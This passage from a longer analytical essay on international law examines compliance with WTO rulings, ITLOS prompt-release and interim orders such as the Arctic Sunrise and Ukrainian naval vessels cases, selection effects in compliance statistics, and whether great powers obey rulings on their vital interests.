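Schwartz and Sykes describe the American government's incentives in the cotton case well. It could not change the main subsidies without Congress, and paying Brazil $147.3 million a year was less damaging than the threatened sanctions. Brazil preferred the money to tariffs that would have hurt its own manufacturers.

This does not make the breach efficient, because the price did not include the losses of any exporter except Brazil. Schwartz and Sykes could answer that the other exporters were free to sue, but Benin, for example, could not have demanded much in return for dropping sanctions. It imports so little from the United States that its sanctions would have worried hardly anyone there.

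The case supports Jackson on the law. The two governments presented the 2010 payments as a way to avoid sanctions until Congress could change the subsidies, not as a substitute for changing them. The 2014 agreement ended the dispute but expressly left open whether the United States had carried out the rulings. If the payments had discharged its duty, the governments could have said so in the agreement.

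In *The Limits of WTO Adjudication*, Colares (2012) defends some non-compliance on practical grounds. After studying disputes over compliance, he concludes that the observed amount is acceptable and even necessary because WTO members have different interests. Even if the system needs this flexibility, it does not follow that a losing state has a right to pay instead of complying.

### When can payment work?

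Posner and Sykes's *Efficient Breach of International Law* extends the economic argument beyond trade and holds that some violations are desirable. But a payment can make up for a violation only if someone can measure the harm. This was fairly easy for music royalties, although even there the parties disagreed about which royalties to count. In the beef dispute, one can estimate the lost exports, but putting a price on Europeans' wish to avoid hormones in their food is much harder.

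The harm must also be something money can repair. A cotton farmer can recover from a bad year if compensation arrives in time, but Texas could not have undone José Medellín's execution by paying Mexico. The state that accepts the payment must also be able to represent the people harmed, as Brazil could for its own cotton farmers but not for those in Benin.

A state that loses a case needs a reason to keep paying compensation. The United States stopped its payments in both the cotton and the music cases. Brazil could still threaten large sanctions and received another $300 million, while the EU, with only $1.1 million a year at stake, is still waiting. This supports the argument in *Why compensation cannot replace trade retaliation in the WTO Dispute Settlement Understanding* (Mercurio, 2009), since voluntary compensation may stop as soon as the threat of retaliation weakens.

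Money could not have settled the dispute over France's atmospheric nuclear tests in the same way. Nobody could recover the fallout or reliably estimate the cost of the illnesses it might cause decades later. Australia and New Zealand could have accepted payment for themselves, but not on behalf of the people of other Pacific islands.

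## Do states obey the interim and release orders of the law of the sea tribunal?

States have mostly obeyed ITLOS, the law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg, when it ordered them to release a fishing boat in return for a bond. Compliance with its interim orders has been weaker. Four of them required a state to free a ship, and only Ghana did so at once. Russia kept a Greenpeace ship for more than six months after one order and three Ukrainian naval vessels for almost six months after another. It eventually released them all but denied that it was carrying out the orders.

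### How a prompt release case works

In June 2007 Russian inspectors detained the *Hoshinmaru*, a Japanese boat licensed to fish off Kamchatka, after finding valuable sockeye salmon under a layer of cheaper fish. A coastal state may arrest foreign boats that break its fishing rules in its exclusive economic zone, but Article 73 of the Law of the Sea Convention requires it to release the boat and crew promptly once the owner posts a reasonable bond. If it does not, and the two governments have not agreed on another court within ten days of the detention, the flag state (where the ship is registered) can apply to ITLOS. Japan did so on 6 July.

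The tribunal aims to open a hearing within about two weeks and to rule within two weeks after the hearing ends. When it sets the bond, it considers the seriousness of the alleged offence, the possible penalties, the value of the ship and its catch, and the amount the coastal state has demanded.

Russia sought a bond of 22 million roubles to release the Japanese vessel *Hoshinmaru*. On 6 August 2007, the tribunal set the bond at 10 million roubles, about $392,000. Russia released the vessel ten days later, and the tribunal praised both sides for their "prompt compliance", according to UN News' *UN Law of the Sea Tribunal welcomes release of Japanese vessel* (2007).

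In *The "Arctic Sunrise" Case (Netherlands/Russia) (ITLOS)*, Rieter (2014) counts nine prompt release cases up to then. Panama and Yemen settled one of them within days, and the tribunal decided the other eight.

| Ship and judgment | Detaining state | Bond it demanded | Bond the tribunal set | What happened to the ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Saiga* (1997) | Guinea | None named | $400,000, plus the fuel cargo Guinea had unloaded | Freed after 12 weeks |
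| *Camouco* (2000) | France | 20 million francs | 8 million francs | Freed |
| *Monte Confurco* (2000) | France | 56.4 million francs | 18 million francs | No refusal to free it is known |
| *Grand Prince* (2001) | France | 11.4 million francs | None, as the tribunal lacked jurisdiction | France kept it |
| *Volga* (2002) | Australia | A$3.3 million | A$1.92 million | Owner did not post the bond; Australia kept it |
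| *Juno Trader* (2004) | Guinea-Bissau | None named | €300,000 | No refusal to free it is known |
| *Hoshinmaru* (2007) | Russia | 22 million roubles | 10 million roubles | Freed after 10 days |
| *Tomimaru* (2007) | Russia | 8.8 million roubles | None, as Russia had already confiscated the ship | Russia kept it |

The tribunal set a bond in six cases, and no detaining state is known to have refused to release a ship once the owner met the terms. Guinea was the slowest, spending weeks disputing the wording of the bank guarantee for the *Saiga*.

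### Why obeying costs little

A prompt release judgment requires much less of a state than most of the rulings states have resisted. The coastal state receives the bond, as security for any fine, before it releases the ship, and its courts can still convict the crew. The tribunal does not call the arrest illegal, so no government has to admit a mistake. The state does lose part of the security. In the four cases where the tribunal replaced a coastal state's figure with its own, it cut the bond by 42 to 68 percent.

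Even this concession annoyed some governments. Guilfoyle and Miles (2014) note in *Provisional Measures and the MV Arctic Sunrise* that France argued in the *Monte Confurco* case that shipowners were using the procedure to undermine the fight against illegal fishing. France had some reason to complain, since its navy caught the *Camouco* again in 2002 under a new name. But many of these governments also have ships that other states might detain. Russia, for example, obeyed the tribunal in the *Hoshinmaru* case five years after using the same procedure against Australia in ITLOS's *The "Volga" Case (Russian Federation v. Australia)* (2002).

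The procedure fails if the coastal state disposes of the ship first. Russia detained another Japanese boat, the *Tomimaru*, in late 2006, and a local court ordered it confiscated that December. Japan did not apply to ITLOS until July 2007. On 26 July, after the hearing, Russia's Supreme Court rejected the owner's last appeal. Eleven days later the tribunal held that there was nothing left to release. It warned that a state could not defeat the procedure by confiscating a ship in unjustified haste, but it did not find that Russia had done so.

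Flag states have hardly used prompt release since then. In November 2022 the Marshall Islands applied for the release of the *Heroic Idun*, an oil tanker held by Equatorial Guinea. The next day Equatorial Guinea handed the ship over to Nigeria, which wanted to prosecute the crew, and the Marshall Islands withdrew the application. Nigeria freed the tanker in May 2023 after a plea bargain.

### The interim orders

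Prompt release covers only arrests for fishing and pollution offences. For anything else, a state has to start a full case and ask for provisional measures, which are binding interim orders. The tribunal issued ten sets of these orders between 1998 and 2019.

| Case and date of order | What the tribunal required | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| *Saiga (No. 2)*, 1998 | Guinea to take no further legal action over the arrest | Guinea had already freed the ship, and lost the case in 1999 |
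| *Southern Bluefin Tuna*, 1999 | Japan, Australia and New Zealand to respect agreed catch limits | Arbitrators found in 2000 that they lacked jurisdiction and revoked the order |
| *MOX Plant*, 2001 | Ireland and Britain to consult about a nuclear fuel plant | Talks took place; Britain started the plant that month |
| *Land Reclamation*, 2003 | Malaysia and Singapore to appoint experts to study Singapore's building work | Settlement in 2005, based on the experts' report |
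| *ARA Libertad*, 2012 | Ghana to free an Argentine navy ship | Ship left after four days |
| *Arctic Sunrise*, 2013 | Russia to free a Dutch ship and 30 people against a bond | Foreign crew left after five weeks; Russia lifted the ship's arrest after six months |
| *Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire*, 2015 | Ghana to drill no new wells in a disputed area | Judges found in 2017 that Ghana had not breached the order |
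| *Enrica Lexie*, 2015 | India and Italy to suspend their court proceedings | India's Supreme Court did so after two days |
| *Ukrainian naval vessels*, 2019 | Russia to free three vessels and 24 servicemen | Men returned after 15 weeks, vessels after 25 |
| *San Padre Pio*, 2019 | Nigeria to free a Swiss tanker against a $14 million bond | Ship left in 2021 after a settlement |

The tribunal also turned down requests over ships that Spain and Mexico had detained, in 2010 and 2024.

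States have resisted the orders to free a ship more than the orders to consult or show restraint, which also demanded less of them. Ireland asked the tribunal to stop Britain from starting the MOX plant. The judges refused, so Britain could start it that month without disobeying the tribunal.

In October 2012 a Ghanaian judge impounded the Argentine training ship *Libertad* at the request of a hedge fund that held unpaid Argentine bonds. ITLOS unanimously ordered Ghana to release the ship without conditions. The order suited Ghana's government, which had supported Argentina's claim that a warship was immune. President Bush had also wanted to comply with the *Avena* judgment but could not make Texas follow it, whereas Ghana's government was able to get the ship out of port. The two states then ended their arbitration by agreement.

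India had more to lose in the *Enrica Lexie* case. In February 2012 two Italian marines guarding an oil tanker shot dead two Indian fishermen, whom they apparently took for pirates. Italy asked the tribunal to make India stop prosecuting the marines and let both stay in Italy until the case ended. In August 2015 the tribunal granted only part of this request, telling both countries to suspend their own proceedings. India therefore kept its claim to try the men, and one of them had to remain in Delhi. He went home in May 2016, after the arbitrators asked the two states to cooperate on his return and India's Supreme Court approved it.

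In 2020 the arbitrators held that the marines were immune from Indian courts but that Italy owed compensation. India's Supreme Court closed the criminal case in June 2021, after Italy paid 100 million rupees. India gave up in stages a prosecution that mattered a great deal to the public, and the bereaved families received money.

Statistics on the Convention's tribunals generally count cases rather than measure compliance. Wolters Kluwer's *Law of the Sea Disputes* (2026) reports that states had started more than 20 Annex VII cases by 1 August 2026 and moved eight of them to ITLOS. Of the remaining 15, 14 had ended. The recently concluded cases included one between Ukraine and Russia and one between the Marshall Islands and Equatorial Guinea. In two of the 15, one party did not take part at all: China in the South China Sea case and Russia in the *Arctic Sunrise* case.

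### The *Arctic Sunrise*

On 18 September 2013 Greenpeace activists tried to climb the Prirazlomnaya, an oil platform that the Russian company Gazprom owned in Russia's exclusive economic zone. They had come in inflatable boats from the *Arctic Sunrise*, an icebreaker registered in the Netherlands. Oude Elferink's *The Arctic Sunrise Incident* describes conflicting accounts of their plan. The Netherlands, relying on Greenpeace, told the tribunal that the activists meant to attach a small banner. One activist later said that they hoped to shut the platform down for one to three weeks.

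The Russian coast guard arrested two climbers, ordered the ship to stop and fired warning shots. The next day armed agents boarded the ship from a helicopter, and the coast guard towed it to Murmansk. Prosecutors charged all 30 people on board with piracy. President Putin conceded they were "obviously" not pirates, according to Guilfoyle and Miles, but said they had formally tried to seize the platform. Investigators changed the charge to hooliganism in October.

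The Netherlands started arbitration on 4 October and asked ITLOS for interim measures on 21 October, after the two-week wait the Convention requires. It argued that only the flag state may normally board a ship outside territorial waters. The main exception is hot pursuit, in which a coastal state may board a ship after chasing it without a break from the area where the ship broke the law.

#### Russia's refusal and the order

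Russia told the tribunal on 22 October that it would not take part. When it joined the Convention, it had declared that it did not accept binding decisions on disputes about law enforcement at sea. Bogush, in *"Arctic Sunrise" Case in the International Tribunal*, calls the refusal to take part Russia's first boycott of a case between states at an international court.

Russia's objection was weak. The Convention lets states exclude law enforcement disputes only if they concern fishing or marine research, and the tribunal read Russia's declaration in that narrower sense. Guilfoyle and Miles point out that even the Russian judge, Vladimir Golitsyn, did not contest this reading. He dissented because he thought the coast guard had carried out a lawful hot pursuit and the Netherlands had gone to arbitration before properly discussing the dispute.

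On 22 November the tribunal ruled by 19 votes to 2 that Russia had to release the ship and all 30 people immediately, and let them leave the country, once the Netherlands posted a €3.6 million bond (ITLOS, *Tribunal Orders the Release of the Arctic Sunrise and the Detained Persons*, 2013). Both states had to report on their compliance by 2 December. Golitsyn and another judge thought the tribunal could order release on bond only under the prompt release procedure. Oude Elferink disagrees because the Convention allows any interim measure that suits the circumstances.

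The Netherlands issued a guarantee through a Moscow bank on 2 December. The bank could revoke the guarantee if Russia did not collect it by 2 June 2014, according to the Dutch government's *Report on compliance with the provisional measures* (2013). Russia never collected it, according to the arbitral award reproduced in *Arctic Sunrise Arbitration (Netherlands v. Russia) (Perm. Ct. Arb.)* by Kill (2016), and apparently filed no report with the tribunal.

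#### Amnesty, awards and settlement

Russian courts had already released most of the crew on bail when the order came, as Hogan (2013) reported for Reuters, but the crew could not leave the country. On 18 December the Russian parliament passed an amnesty for the twentieth anniversary of the constitution, after amending the bill at the last moment to cover the charges against them. The foreign crew members had permission to leave by 29 December. Russia lifted the arrest of the ship on 6 June 2014, and it sailed from Murmansk on 1 August.

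The arbitration continued without Russia. In August 2015 the five arbitrators unanimously held that the boarding was illegal because the coast guard had interrupted its hot pursuit. They also found that Russia had breached the Convention by failing to comply with the ITLOS order and by refusing to pay its share of the tribunal's costs. Nine days before the ruling, the Russian foreign ministry had published a paper defending the arrest, but said it was not a submission in the case.

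In July 2017 the arbitrators set the compensation at almost €5.4 million plus interest. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Tribunal Renders Award on Compensation* (2017) lists about €1.7 million for the ship, €2.5 million for costs and losses from the crew's detention, and €600,000 for the wrong done to the detainees. The rest was for the bank guarantee and Russia's unpaid share of the costs. For the wrong done to the detainees, the Netherlands had claimed €1,000 per person for each day of detention, or €1.7 million. The arbitrators awarded much less because conditions had been tolerable, but they treated it as an aggravating factor that Russia had kept the foreigners from leaving for a month, in breach of the order.

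Russia rejected the awards but settled with the Netherlands on 17 May 2019. Although the terms are confidential, *Settlement of the Dispute concerning the Arctic Sunrise* (Oude Elferink, 2019) cites press reports that Russia agreed to pay at least €2.7 million, half the damages. Both governments reserved their legal positions. Their joint statement nevertheless draws on the award in saying that a coastal state "should tolerate some level of nuisance" from protests at sea, and that its response must be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. The statement does not address hot pursuit, on which Russia had lost.

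Other governments did little to press Russia over the order. When the Convention's members met in 2014, several delegations stressed, but only in vague terms, the importance of taking part in cases and complying with the decisions, according to *Arctic Sunrise (Netherlands v. Russia); In re Arctic Sunrise (Netherlands v. Russia)* (2016).

### The Ukrainian naval vessels

Eight days after that settlement, ITLOS issued a similar order against Russia. On 25 November 2018 the Russian coast guard had fired on and seized two Ukrainian gunboats and a tug near the Kerch Strait, which connects the Black Sea with the Sea of Azov. Russia charged the 24 servicemen on board with crossing its border illegally.

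Russia argued that the clash was a military activity, a category both states had excluded from the tribunal's jurisdiction. Mondaq's *International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea prescribes provisional measures* recounts that Russia sent the judges a written statement but stayed away from the hearing, while reserving the right to take part in the arbitration. The tribunal thought the incident looked more like law enforcement, partly because Russia was prosecuting the men under ordinary criminal law. On 25 May 2019 it ordered Russia, by 19 votes to 1, to release the vessels and the men immediately, this time without requiring a bond.

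The men went home on 7 September, when Russia and Ukraine exchanged 35 prisoners each. Russia handed over the vessels on 18 November, three weeks before a summit in Paris on the war in eastern Ukraine. Russia said its investigators no longer needed the vessels as evidence. Ukraine's navy complained that the Russians had stripped them of equipment, including the toilets.

Russia's legal objection was partly right. In 2022 the arbitrators held that some of the events of 25 November were military activities outside their jurisdiction, but that the later detention of the men and vessels was not a military activity. Since the order concerned that detention, the ruling did not excuse Russia's delay in obeying it.

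### Defiance or compliance under another name?

In both cases Russia eventually did most of what the tribunal had ordered, while denying that it had to. Critics can reasonably call its treatment of the *Arctic Sunrise* defiance. The tribunal ordered Russia to release the ship and crew "immediately" once the Netherlands posted a bond, but Russia then kept the foreigners for almost four more weeks and the ship for six more months. Oude Elferink wrote in 2014 that Russia had done nothing to comply, and that the amnesty let it escape an awkward situation without seeming to give way. According to IISTL's *Compensation for the unlawful arrest and detention of the Arctic Sunrise*, Russia said that it had released the ship and crew under national law and that the order had played no decisive part.

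Russia's actions could also be called disguised compliance. ITLOS's *The "Arctic Sunrise" Case (Kingdom of the Netherlands v. Russian Federation)* records that Russia, even while refusing to appear, had told the tribunal it was ready to keep looking for a mutually acceptable solution. The original amnesty bill did not cover the hooliganism charges, but parliament added them within four weeks of the order. An amnesty implies that there was something to forgive, so it suited a government that wanted to end the dispute without admitting that the arrests were wrong. Russia also released the ship without collecting the security the tribunal had offered it.

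This argument assumes that the order influenced Russia, and the evidence for that is weak. The same amnesty freed two members of the punk band Pussy Riot, whose imprisonment had also drawn worldwide criticism, though no international tribunal had ordered their release. The Winter Olympics in Sochi were seven weeks away, which gave the government its own reason to resolve embarrassing cases. Russian courts had also begun granting the crew bail before the tribunal ruled. And if the order had been decisive, Russia should have released the ship along with the crew, because the order covered both. It kept the ship, which attracted far less attention than the 30 prisoners, for another five months.

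The 2019 settlement is a better example of compliance that a state can deny, though Russia complied only partly with the damages award. Russia paid half of the award more than five years after the crew had left, and accepted wording from the award it had rejected. Olympic publicity cannot explain either concession. Russia probably wanted better relations with the Netherlands, but without the award there would have been no fixed sum to halve.

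If compliance means conduct that matches a ruling, whatever the motive, Russia complied late with the orders to free the *Arctic Sunrise* and its crew, and did not comply with the order to report. Russia's denial that it was bound does not change this assessment, but it matters to other states, because a government that claims to have acted out of generosity has not committed itself to obeying the next order. When Russia seized the Ukrainian vessels five years later, it again kept them after an order to release them.

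The release of the Ukrainian servicemen is harder to count even as late compliance. The tribunal had ordered Russia to free them without conditions, but Ukraine had to hand over prisoners in return. One was a former separatist commander whom Dutch prosecutors wanted to question about the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. Russia made no such demand, at least publicly, when it returned the vessels ten weeks later.

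## Does binding force itself raise compliance, even for great powers?

Binding force probably raises compliance somewhat, mainly among governments that are undecided about complying or whose courts, trading partners or neighbours take the duty to comply seriously. No study has isolated the effect, because states choose which courts to accept and often which disputes to send to them. No ruling by the ICJ or a law of the sea tribunal has clearly made a permanent member of the Security Council promptly give up something it considered vital to its security.

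### What would have happened without the duty?

Suppose the ICJ finds that Norland's patrol boats are in Sudmark's bay, and Norland withdraws them. To tell whether binding force made the difference, we would need to know whether Norland would also have withdrawn them if the same judges had published the same finding as a recommendation, with the same reasons and publicity. Comparing the ruling with no finding at all would instead show whether courts are useful, and comparing it with a ruling backed by sanctions would test the effect of enforcement.

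Nobody can observe the same dispute both with and without a binding ruling. Compliance rates are a poor substitute for that comparison because of selection effects: the cases that reach a court are not a random sample of disputes. Suppose there are 1,000 disputes in which one government is in the wrong. Half of these governments are ready to give way and half are not, and no ruling can change that. Of the 500 that are ready, 90 agree to go to court because they want a neutral body to take the blame. Of the 500 that are unwilling, only 10 end up there, because a clause in an old treaty obliges them to go. The court rules against all 100. The 90 comply, as they would have given way without a ruling, and the 10 refuse, so the compliance rate is 90 percent although the court has influenced nobody.

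Outside the court, 410 of the other 900 governments (46 percent) give way. A researcher who compared the two rates would conclude that the court had almost doubled compliance.

Selection can also hide a court's influence. Governments that expect to lose and are willing to comply may settle before the judgment, so the governments that remain are the more stubborn ones. Suppose 100 governments receive a judgment, none of them would have complied without it, and 40 then do. The compliance rate is only 40 percent, but the court caused all 40 governments to comply.

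### Do states promise only what is easy?

In the early 1990s, scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states mostly keep their treaties without much enforcement. They blamed most breaches on vague rules, lack of capacity and changed circumstances, and recommended technical help, better dispute settlement and more transparency instead of punishment. The handover of Bakassi fits this view well, since Nigeria needed a timetable and reassurance more than threats.

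Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but thought it showed very little, because states may be complying with agreements that ask little of them. They imagine a school board member who finds that her district's orchestras make hardly any mistakes despite a 75 percent cut in rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play.

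For Downs and colleagues, the equivalent of musical difficulty is the depth of cooperation, the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states each start with a tariff of 100 percent and agree to cut it by the same proportion. Either state can gain in the short run by cheating, and the other can punish it by returning to high tariffs for a time. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. A cut of 5 percent needs the threat of only two periods of punishment. With an interest rate of 5 percent per period, even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

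These figures depend on the payoffs that Downs and colleagues assumed, but the general point applies to courts as well. Releasing a fishing boat against a bond differs little from what a state would have done anyway, whereas stopping a war requires a large change. A high compliance rate across many easy rulings is therefore weak evidence of compliance with difficult ones. The argument fits courts less well than treaties because governments negotiate a treaty's content before they sign it, but often accept a court's jurisdiction decades before a dispute arises. The United States could not have known in 1946 that its declaration would lead to a judgment about the Contras.

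A dispute among scholars about the International Monetary Fund shows how hard it is to separate a treaty's influence from the choice to join it. Governments that accept Article VIII of the Fund's agreement promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that these governments imposed fewer such restrictions than others. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein replied that the Fund encouraged governments to remove their restrictions before they accepted the article, so those that accepted it were already the most likely to comply. Once she corrected for such differences, including unobserved ones, most of the treaty's apparent effect disappeared.

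Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared governments that had accepted Article VIII with similar ones that had not, and still found an effect. Their method can match governments only on things researchers have measured, such as growth or reserves. Von Stein's method can allow for hidden differences, but only by making assumptions that nobody can check. Anyone who studies courts faces the same choice, and has far fewer judgments to study than there are years of monetary policy.

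### Why might a legal duty matter without police?

Even if states select easy cases, a binding ruling could still change what some of them do. One explanation is that a government makes its promises more believable by giving independent judges the final say on whether it has kept them. Other states can then safely offer more in return.

Eric Posner and John Yoo disputed this in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (2005). They argued that states comply more readily with arbitrators whom both sides have chosen for a single dispute, because such arbitrators want future appointments and so look for an outcome both governments can accept. Permanent judges with compulsory jurisdiction, they wrote, may follow their own ideals or the interests of other states, and governments will then ignore them or leave the court. Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter replied the same year in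 *Why States Create International Tribunals*. They objected that Posner and Yoo had left out the European Union's court and the European Court of Human Rights, which are both independent and widely obeyed. They also pointed out that governments can restrain independent judges through means such as appointments, budgets and the wording of treaties.

Neither side can rule out selection effects, since governments probably send their easier disputes to arbitrators they have chosen together. The WTO's history partly supports both sides. Its members created an independent appeals body with compulsory jurisdiction and carried out most of its rulings, at least eventually, which Posner and Yoo would not have expected. But the United States, the most powerful member, then disabled the body, partly because it objected to the judges' independence.

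A ruling can also change behaviour by coordinating expectations, as Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams argued in *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (2004). Suppose Norland and Sudmark both claim a fishing bank worth $4 million a year to whoever fishes there alone. If both send their fleets, they clash and each loses $10 million, so each hopes the other will give way. A court then publicly awards the bank to Sudmark. If Norland now expects Sudmark to send its fleet, its best choice is to stay at home and lose nothing, so it obeys even without fear of punishment for breaking the law.

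This would explain why courts do well with borders, where both sides want to avoid a fight and mainly need to know where to stop. A non-binding recommendation, or even a coin toss, would also work if each government expected the other to follow it. Binding force helps only if it strengthens that expectation. The mechanism fails when one side is not afraid of a clash. If Norland's navy is so strong that Norland would gain $2 million even after a fight, it will send its fleet whatever the judges decide. Nicaragua could not threaten enough harm to deter the United States from a confrontation, and the Philippines can hardly deter China without American help.

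Binding force has a clearer advantage in domestic politics. *Capacity, Commitment, and Compliance*, a study of territorial disputes, finds that governments tend to commit to arbitration when domestic opposition keeps them from negotiating concessions. They then weigh the lost territory against the damage refusal would do to their reputation at home and abroad. A president can blame the loss on a binding judgment, but has to justify following a recommendation. This advantage depends on voters and legislators caring about international law, and it disappears if the president wants to refuse.

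### How do binding and non-binding settlements compare?

Mitchell and Hensel compiled their list of court decisions for *International Institutions and Compliance with Agreements* (2007), which compares binding settlement with the alternatives. The article covers peaceful attempts to settle claims to territory, rivers and sea areas, mostly in the Americas and Western Europe. These attempts included direct talks, mediation by a third party, and binding decisions by arbitrators or judges. The two sides most often reached a settlement and carried it out when they used arbitration or a court.

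This is stronger evidence than a compliance rate alone, because it includes disputes that never went to court. The comparison seems to favour mediation, since a mediated settlement exists only if both governments have agreed to its terms, whereas a court can impose terms that one side hates. But governments that accept arbitration have agreed to obey a decision they have not yet seen, and they may do so only when they are already tired of the dispute. Stephen Gent and Megan Shannon tried to allow for this in a 2010 study of the same kinds of claims by modelling the conditions under which states choose binding methods. They still found that these methods were better at ending disputes, but they could not measure or correct for a government's private willingness to lose.

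Mitchell and Hensel's list of 29 decisions includes three non-binding advisory opinions from the interwar years, on Mosul, the monastery of Saint-Naoum and the Polish-Czechoslovak border at Jaworzina. The list records compliance in all three cases. That does not show that non-binding opinions work as well as judgments, because these opinions concerned the powers or decisions of other bodies that could themselves bind the parties. The list also contains only three decisions that a current or future permanent member of the Security Council wholly or partly lost, all about islets or fishing grounds, so it provides little evidence about great powers and security.

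Trade disputes come closer to testing the effect of binding force, because the same governments fought over the same subjects before and after rulings became almost automatically binding. In *Judicialization Matters!* (2008), Bernhard Zangl compared disputes between the United States and the EU under the GATT, where the loser could block a report, with similar disputes under the WTO. He found that both sides followed the agreed procedures more closely under the WTO, although their conduct was far from perfect.

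The transatlantic quarrels that arose under both systems show how uneven the improvement was:

| Dispute | Under the GATT | Under the WTO |
|---|---|---|
| American tax breaks for exporters | Panel ruled in 1976; members adopted the report in 1981; Congress created a similar tax break in 1984 | Lost in 2000; Congress repealed the main provisions in 2004 |
| European banana rules | EU blocked two reports | EU changed its rules in stages |
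| European ban on hormone-treated beef | EU blocked the American request for an expert group | EU commissioned studies but kept the ban |

Compliance improved in the first two disputes, but the beef ban stayed in place under both systems. Zangl could trace what each government did and why, which a statistical study of hundreds of cases cannot do. But a handful of disputes between two parties may not be representative of other disputes, and a government can obey the procedures without removing an illegal measure.

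The larger problem is that binding reports arrived in 1995 together with automatic access to panels, an appeals body and much easier permission to retaliate. If the United States repealed a tax break that it would have kept under the GATT, the cause could have been the legal duty to comply or the EU's right to retaliate against $4 billion of trade. Zangl's comparison shows that these changes together mattered, but not how much of the effect came from binding force.

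Overall success rates do not show that binding force has a large effect either. Robert Hudec, who studied the GATT's disputes from 1948 to 1989, found that almost nine in ten valid complaints ended with the complainant at least partly satisfied. Kucik and colleagues found that WTO members eventually carried out about 70 percent of adverse rulings. The figures are not comparable, since Hudec counted partial success and settlements without a ruling, and the WTO's rules reach much further into domestic law. But they do suggest that governments often complied when they had the power to refuse. Blocked reports surged in the 1980s, and Chang (2007), in *The Evolution and Utilization of the GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement Mechanism*, suggests that losing governments had more reason to block a ruling when its legal basis was controversial.

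The other comparisons point in the same direction but are inconclusive. Compliance with the ICJ's interim orders rose after the Court declared them binding, though apparently not during wars. Nonbinding advisory opinions have seldom changed the behavior of states with much at stake, but binding rulings have seldom done so either.

### Does any great power accept a ruling on its vital interests?

The day before the South China Sea award, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison predicted that China would ignore it, as any other great power would. In *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers, Will Ignore an International Legal Verdict* (2016), he argued that none of the Security Council's permanent members had ever obeyed an international tribunal's ruling that, "in their view", damaged their sovereignty or security. The National Interest's *Can China Really Ignore International Law?* quotes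 and disputes this claim.

The words "in their view" make the claim hard to test, because whenever a great power accepts a ruling, one can say that it did not really consider its vital interests at stake. A fair test has to judge the stakes by what the government was defending before it lost. The table lists the best-known rulings by the ICJ and law of the sea tribunals that went at least partly against a permanent member, ordered from lowest to highest stakes.

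| Ruling | Losing power | At stake | Took part? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian fisheries (1951) | Britain | Fishing off Norway | Yes | Complied |
| Minquiers and Ecrehos (1953) | France | Islets in the English Channel | Yes | Complied |
| Ambatielos (1953) | Britain | Duty to arbitrate a Greek shipowner's claim | Yes | Complied |
| Gulf of Maine (1984) | United States | Fishing grounds and seabed | Yes | Complied |
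| *Camouco* (2000) | France | A fishing boat | Yes | Complied |
| *Hoshinmaru* (2007) | Russia | A fishing boat | Yes | Complied |
| Equatorial Guinea's building, interim order (2016) | France | A mansion in Paris | Yes | Complied |
| Chagos marine reserve (2015) | Britain | A fishing ban | Yes | Held talks but kept the reserve |
| Certain Iranian Assets (2023) | United States | Compensation for Iranian companies | Yes | No payment known |
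| Delays of execution, interim orders (1998, 1999, 2008) | United States | Control of criminal justice | Yes, but no hearing in 1999 | Executions went ahead |
| Avena (2004) | United States | Review of death sentences | Yes | Mostly not carried out |
| *Arctic Sunrise* (2013) | Russia | Policing around an oil platform | No | Late release, half the damages |
| Sanctions on Iran, interim order (2018) | United States | Sanctions policy | Yes | Kept the sanctions, left the treaty |
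| Crimean Tatars, interim order (2017) | Russia | Control of Crimea | Yes | Refused |
| Ukrainian naval vessels (2019) | Russia | Control of the Kerch Strait | In writing only | Late release |
| Nuclear Tests, interim order (1973) | France | Nuclear weapons programme | No | Refused |
| Nicaragua (1986) | United States | Cold War policy in Central America | Left halfway | Refused |
| South China Sea (2016) | China | Control of disputed waters | No | Refused most of it |
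| Ukraine, interim order (2022) | Russia | A war | No | Refused |

The great powers complied with seven of the eleven rulings with limited stakes. They did not comply promptly and in full with any of the eight that touched on security, control of territory or foreign policy. The only late compliance was by Russia, in two cases. These nineteen rulings were chosen because they are well known, so they are not a proper sample, and another researcher might classify a few differently. But reclassifying one or two would not change the pattern.

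Taken literally, Allison's claim is still too broad. In the Minquiers case, France accepted the Court's decision that the islets were British, although it had argued that they were French territory. Britain has also obeyed the European Court of Human Rights on matters it called national security. In 1996 that court barred Britain from deporting Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist whom the government considered a threat. Britain released him and created a special commission to hear such cases. In 1999 the court ruled against Britain's ban on homosexuals in the armed forces, which the defence ministry had justified as necessary for morale and fighting power. Britain lifted the ban within four months.

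Neither judgment threatened Britain's control of territory, its weapons or its ability to fight a war. The European court also works within a close group of states whose judges and parliaments usually support it. The two cases show that a great power may comply on a security question when the loss is tolerable and refusal would damage institutions it values.

China's compliance with a WTO ruling on rare earths is another partial exception. In 2014 China lost a case over its export limits on these metals, which manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. It dropped its quotas and export duties the following year. But China had defended the limits as conservation, and it has since restricted exports again through licences that it justifies on national security grounds. The American steel and aluminium tariffs fit Allison's claim better. The United States presented them as a security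 measure and then denied that any panel could judge them.

#### Refusal first, compliance later

Allison's critics objected mainly to his short time horizon. A Rappler article pointed out that major powers had sometimes rejected both an arbitration and its result but still ended up complying. The National Interest likewise argued that small countries can eventually prevail. Russia's settlement over the *Arctic Sunrise* is the best example in the table, and China did let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal for some years. But China's retreat was reversible, and Russia had already done what it wanted by the time it paid, so the ruling did not constrain it much.

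The rulings had some value for the states that won them. China's foreign ministry published a detailed rebuttal as soon as the tribunal had ruled, as Fortune (2016) reported, and China-US Focus described a diplomatic campaign that had begun even earlier. China had to work to win support from friendly states and limit criticism from others, and governments do not usually spend so much effort on decisions they consider meaningless. It is less clear that binding force was the reason, since Israel and Britain also campaigned against non-binding advisory opinions. The award may have mattered mostly because five independent arbitrators had examined China's claims and found them illegal.

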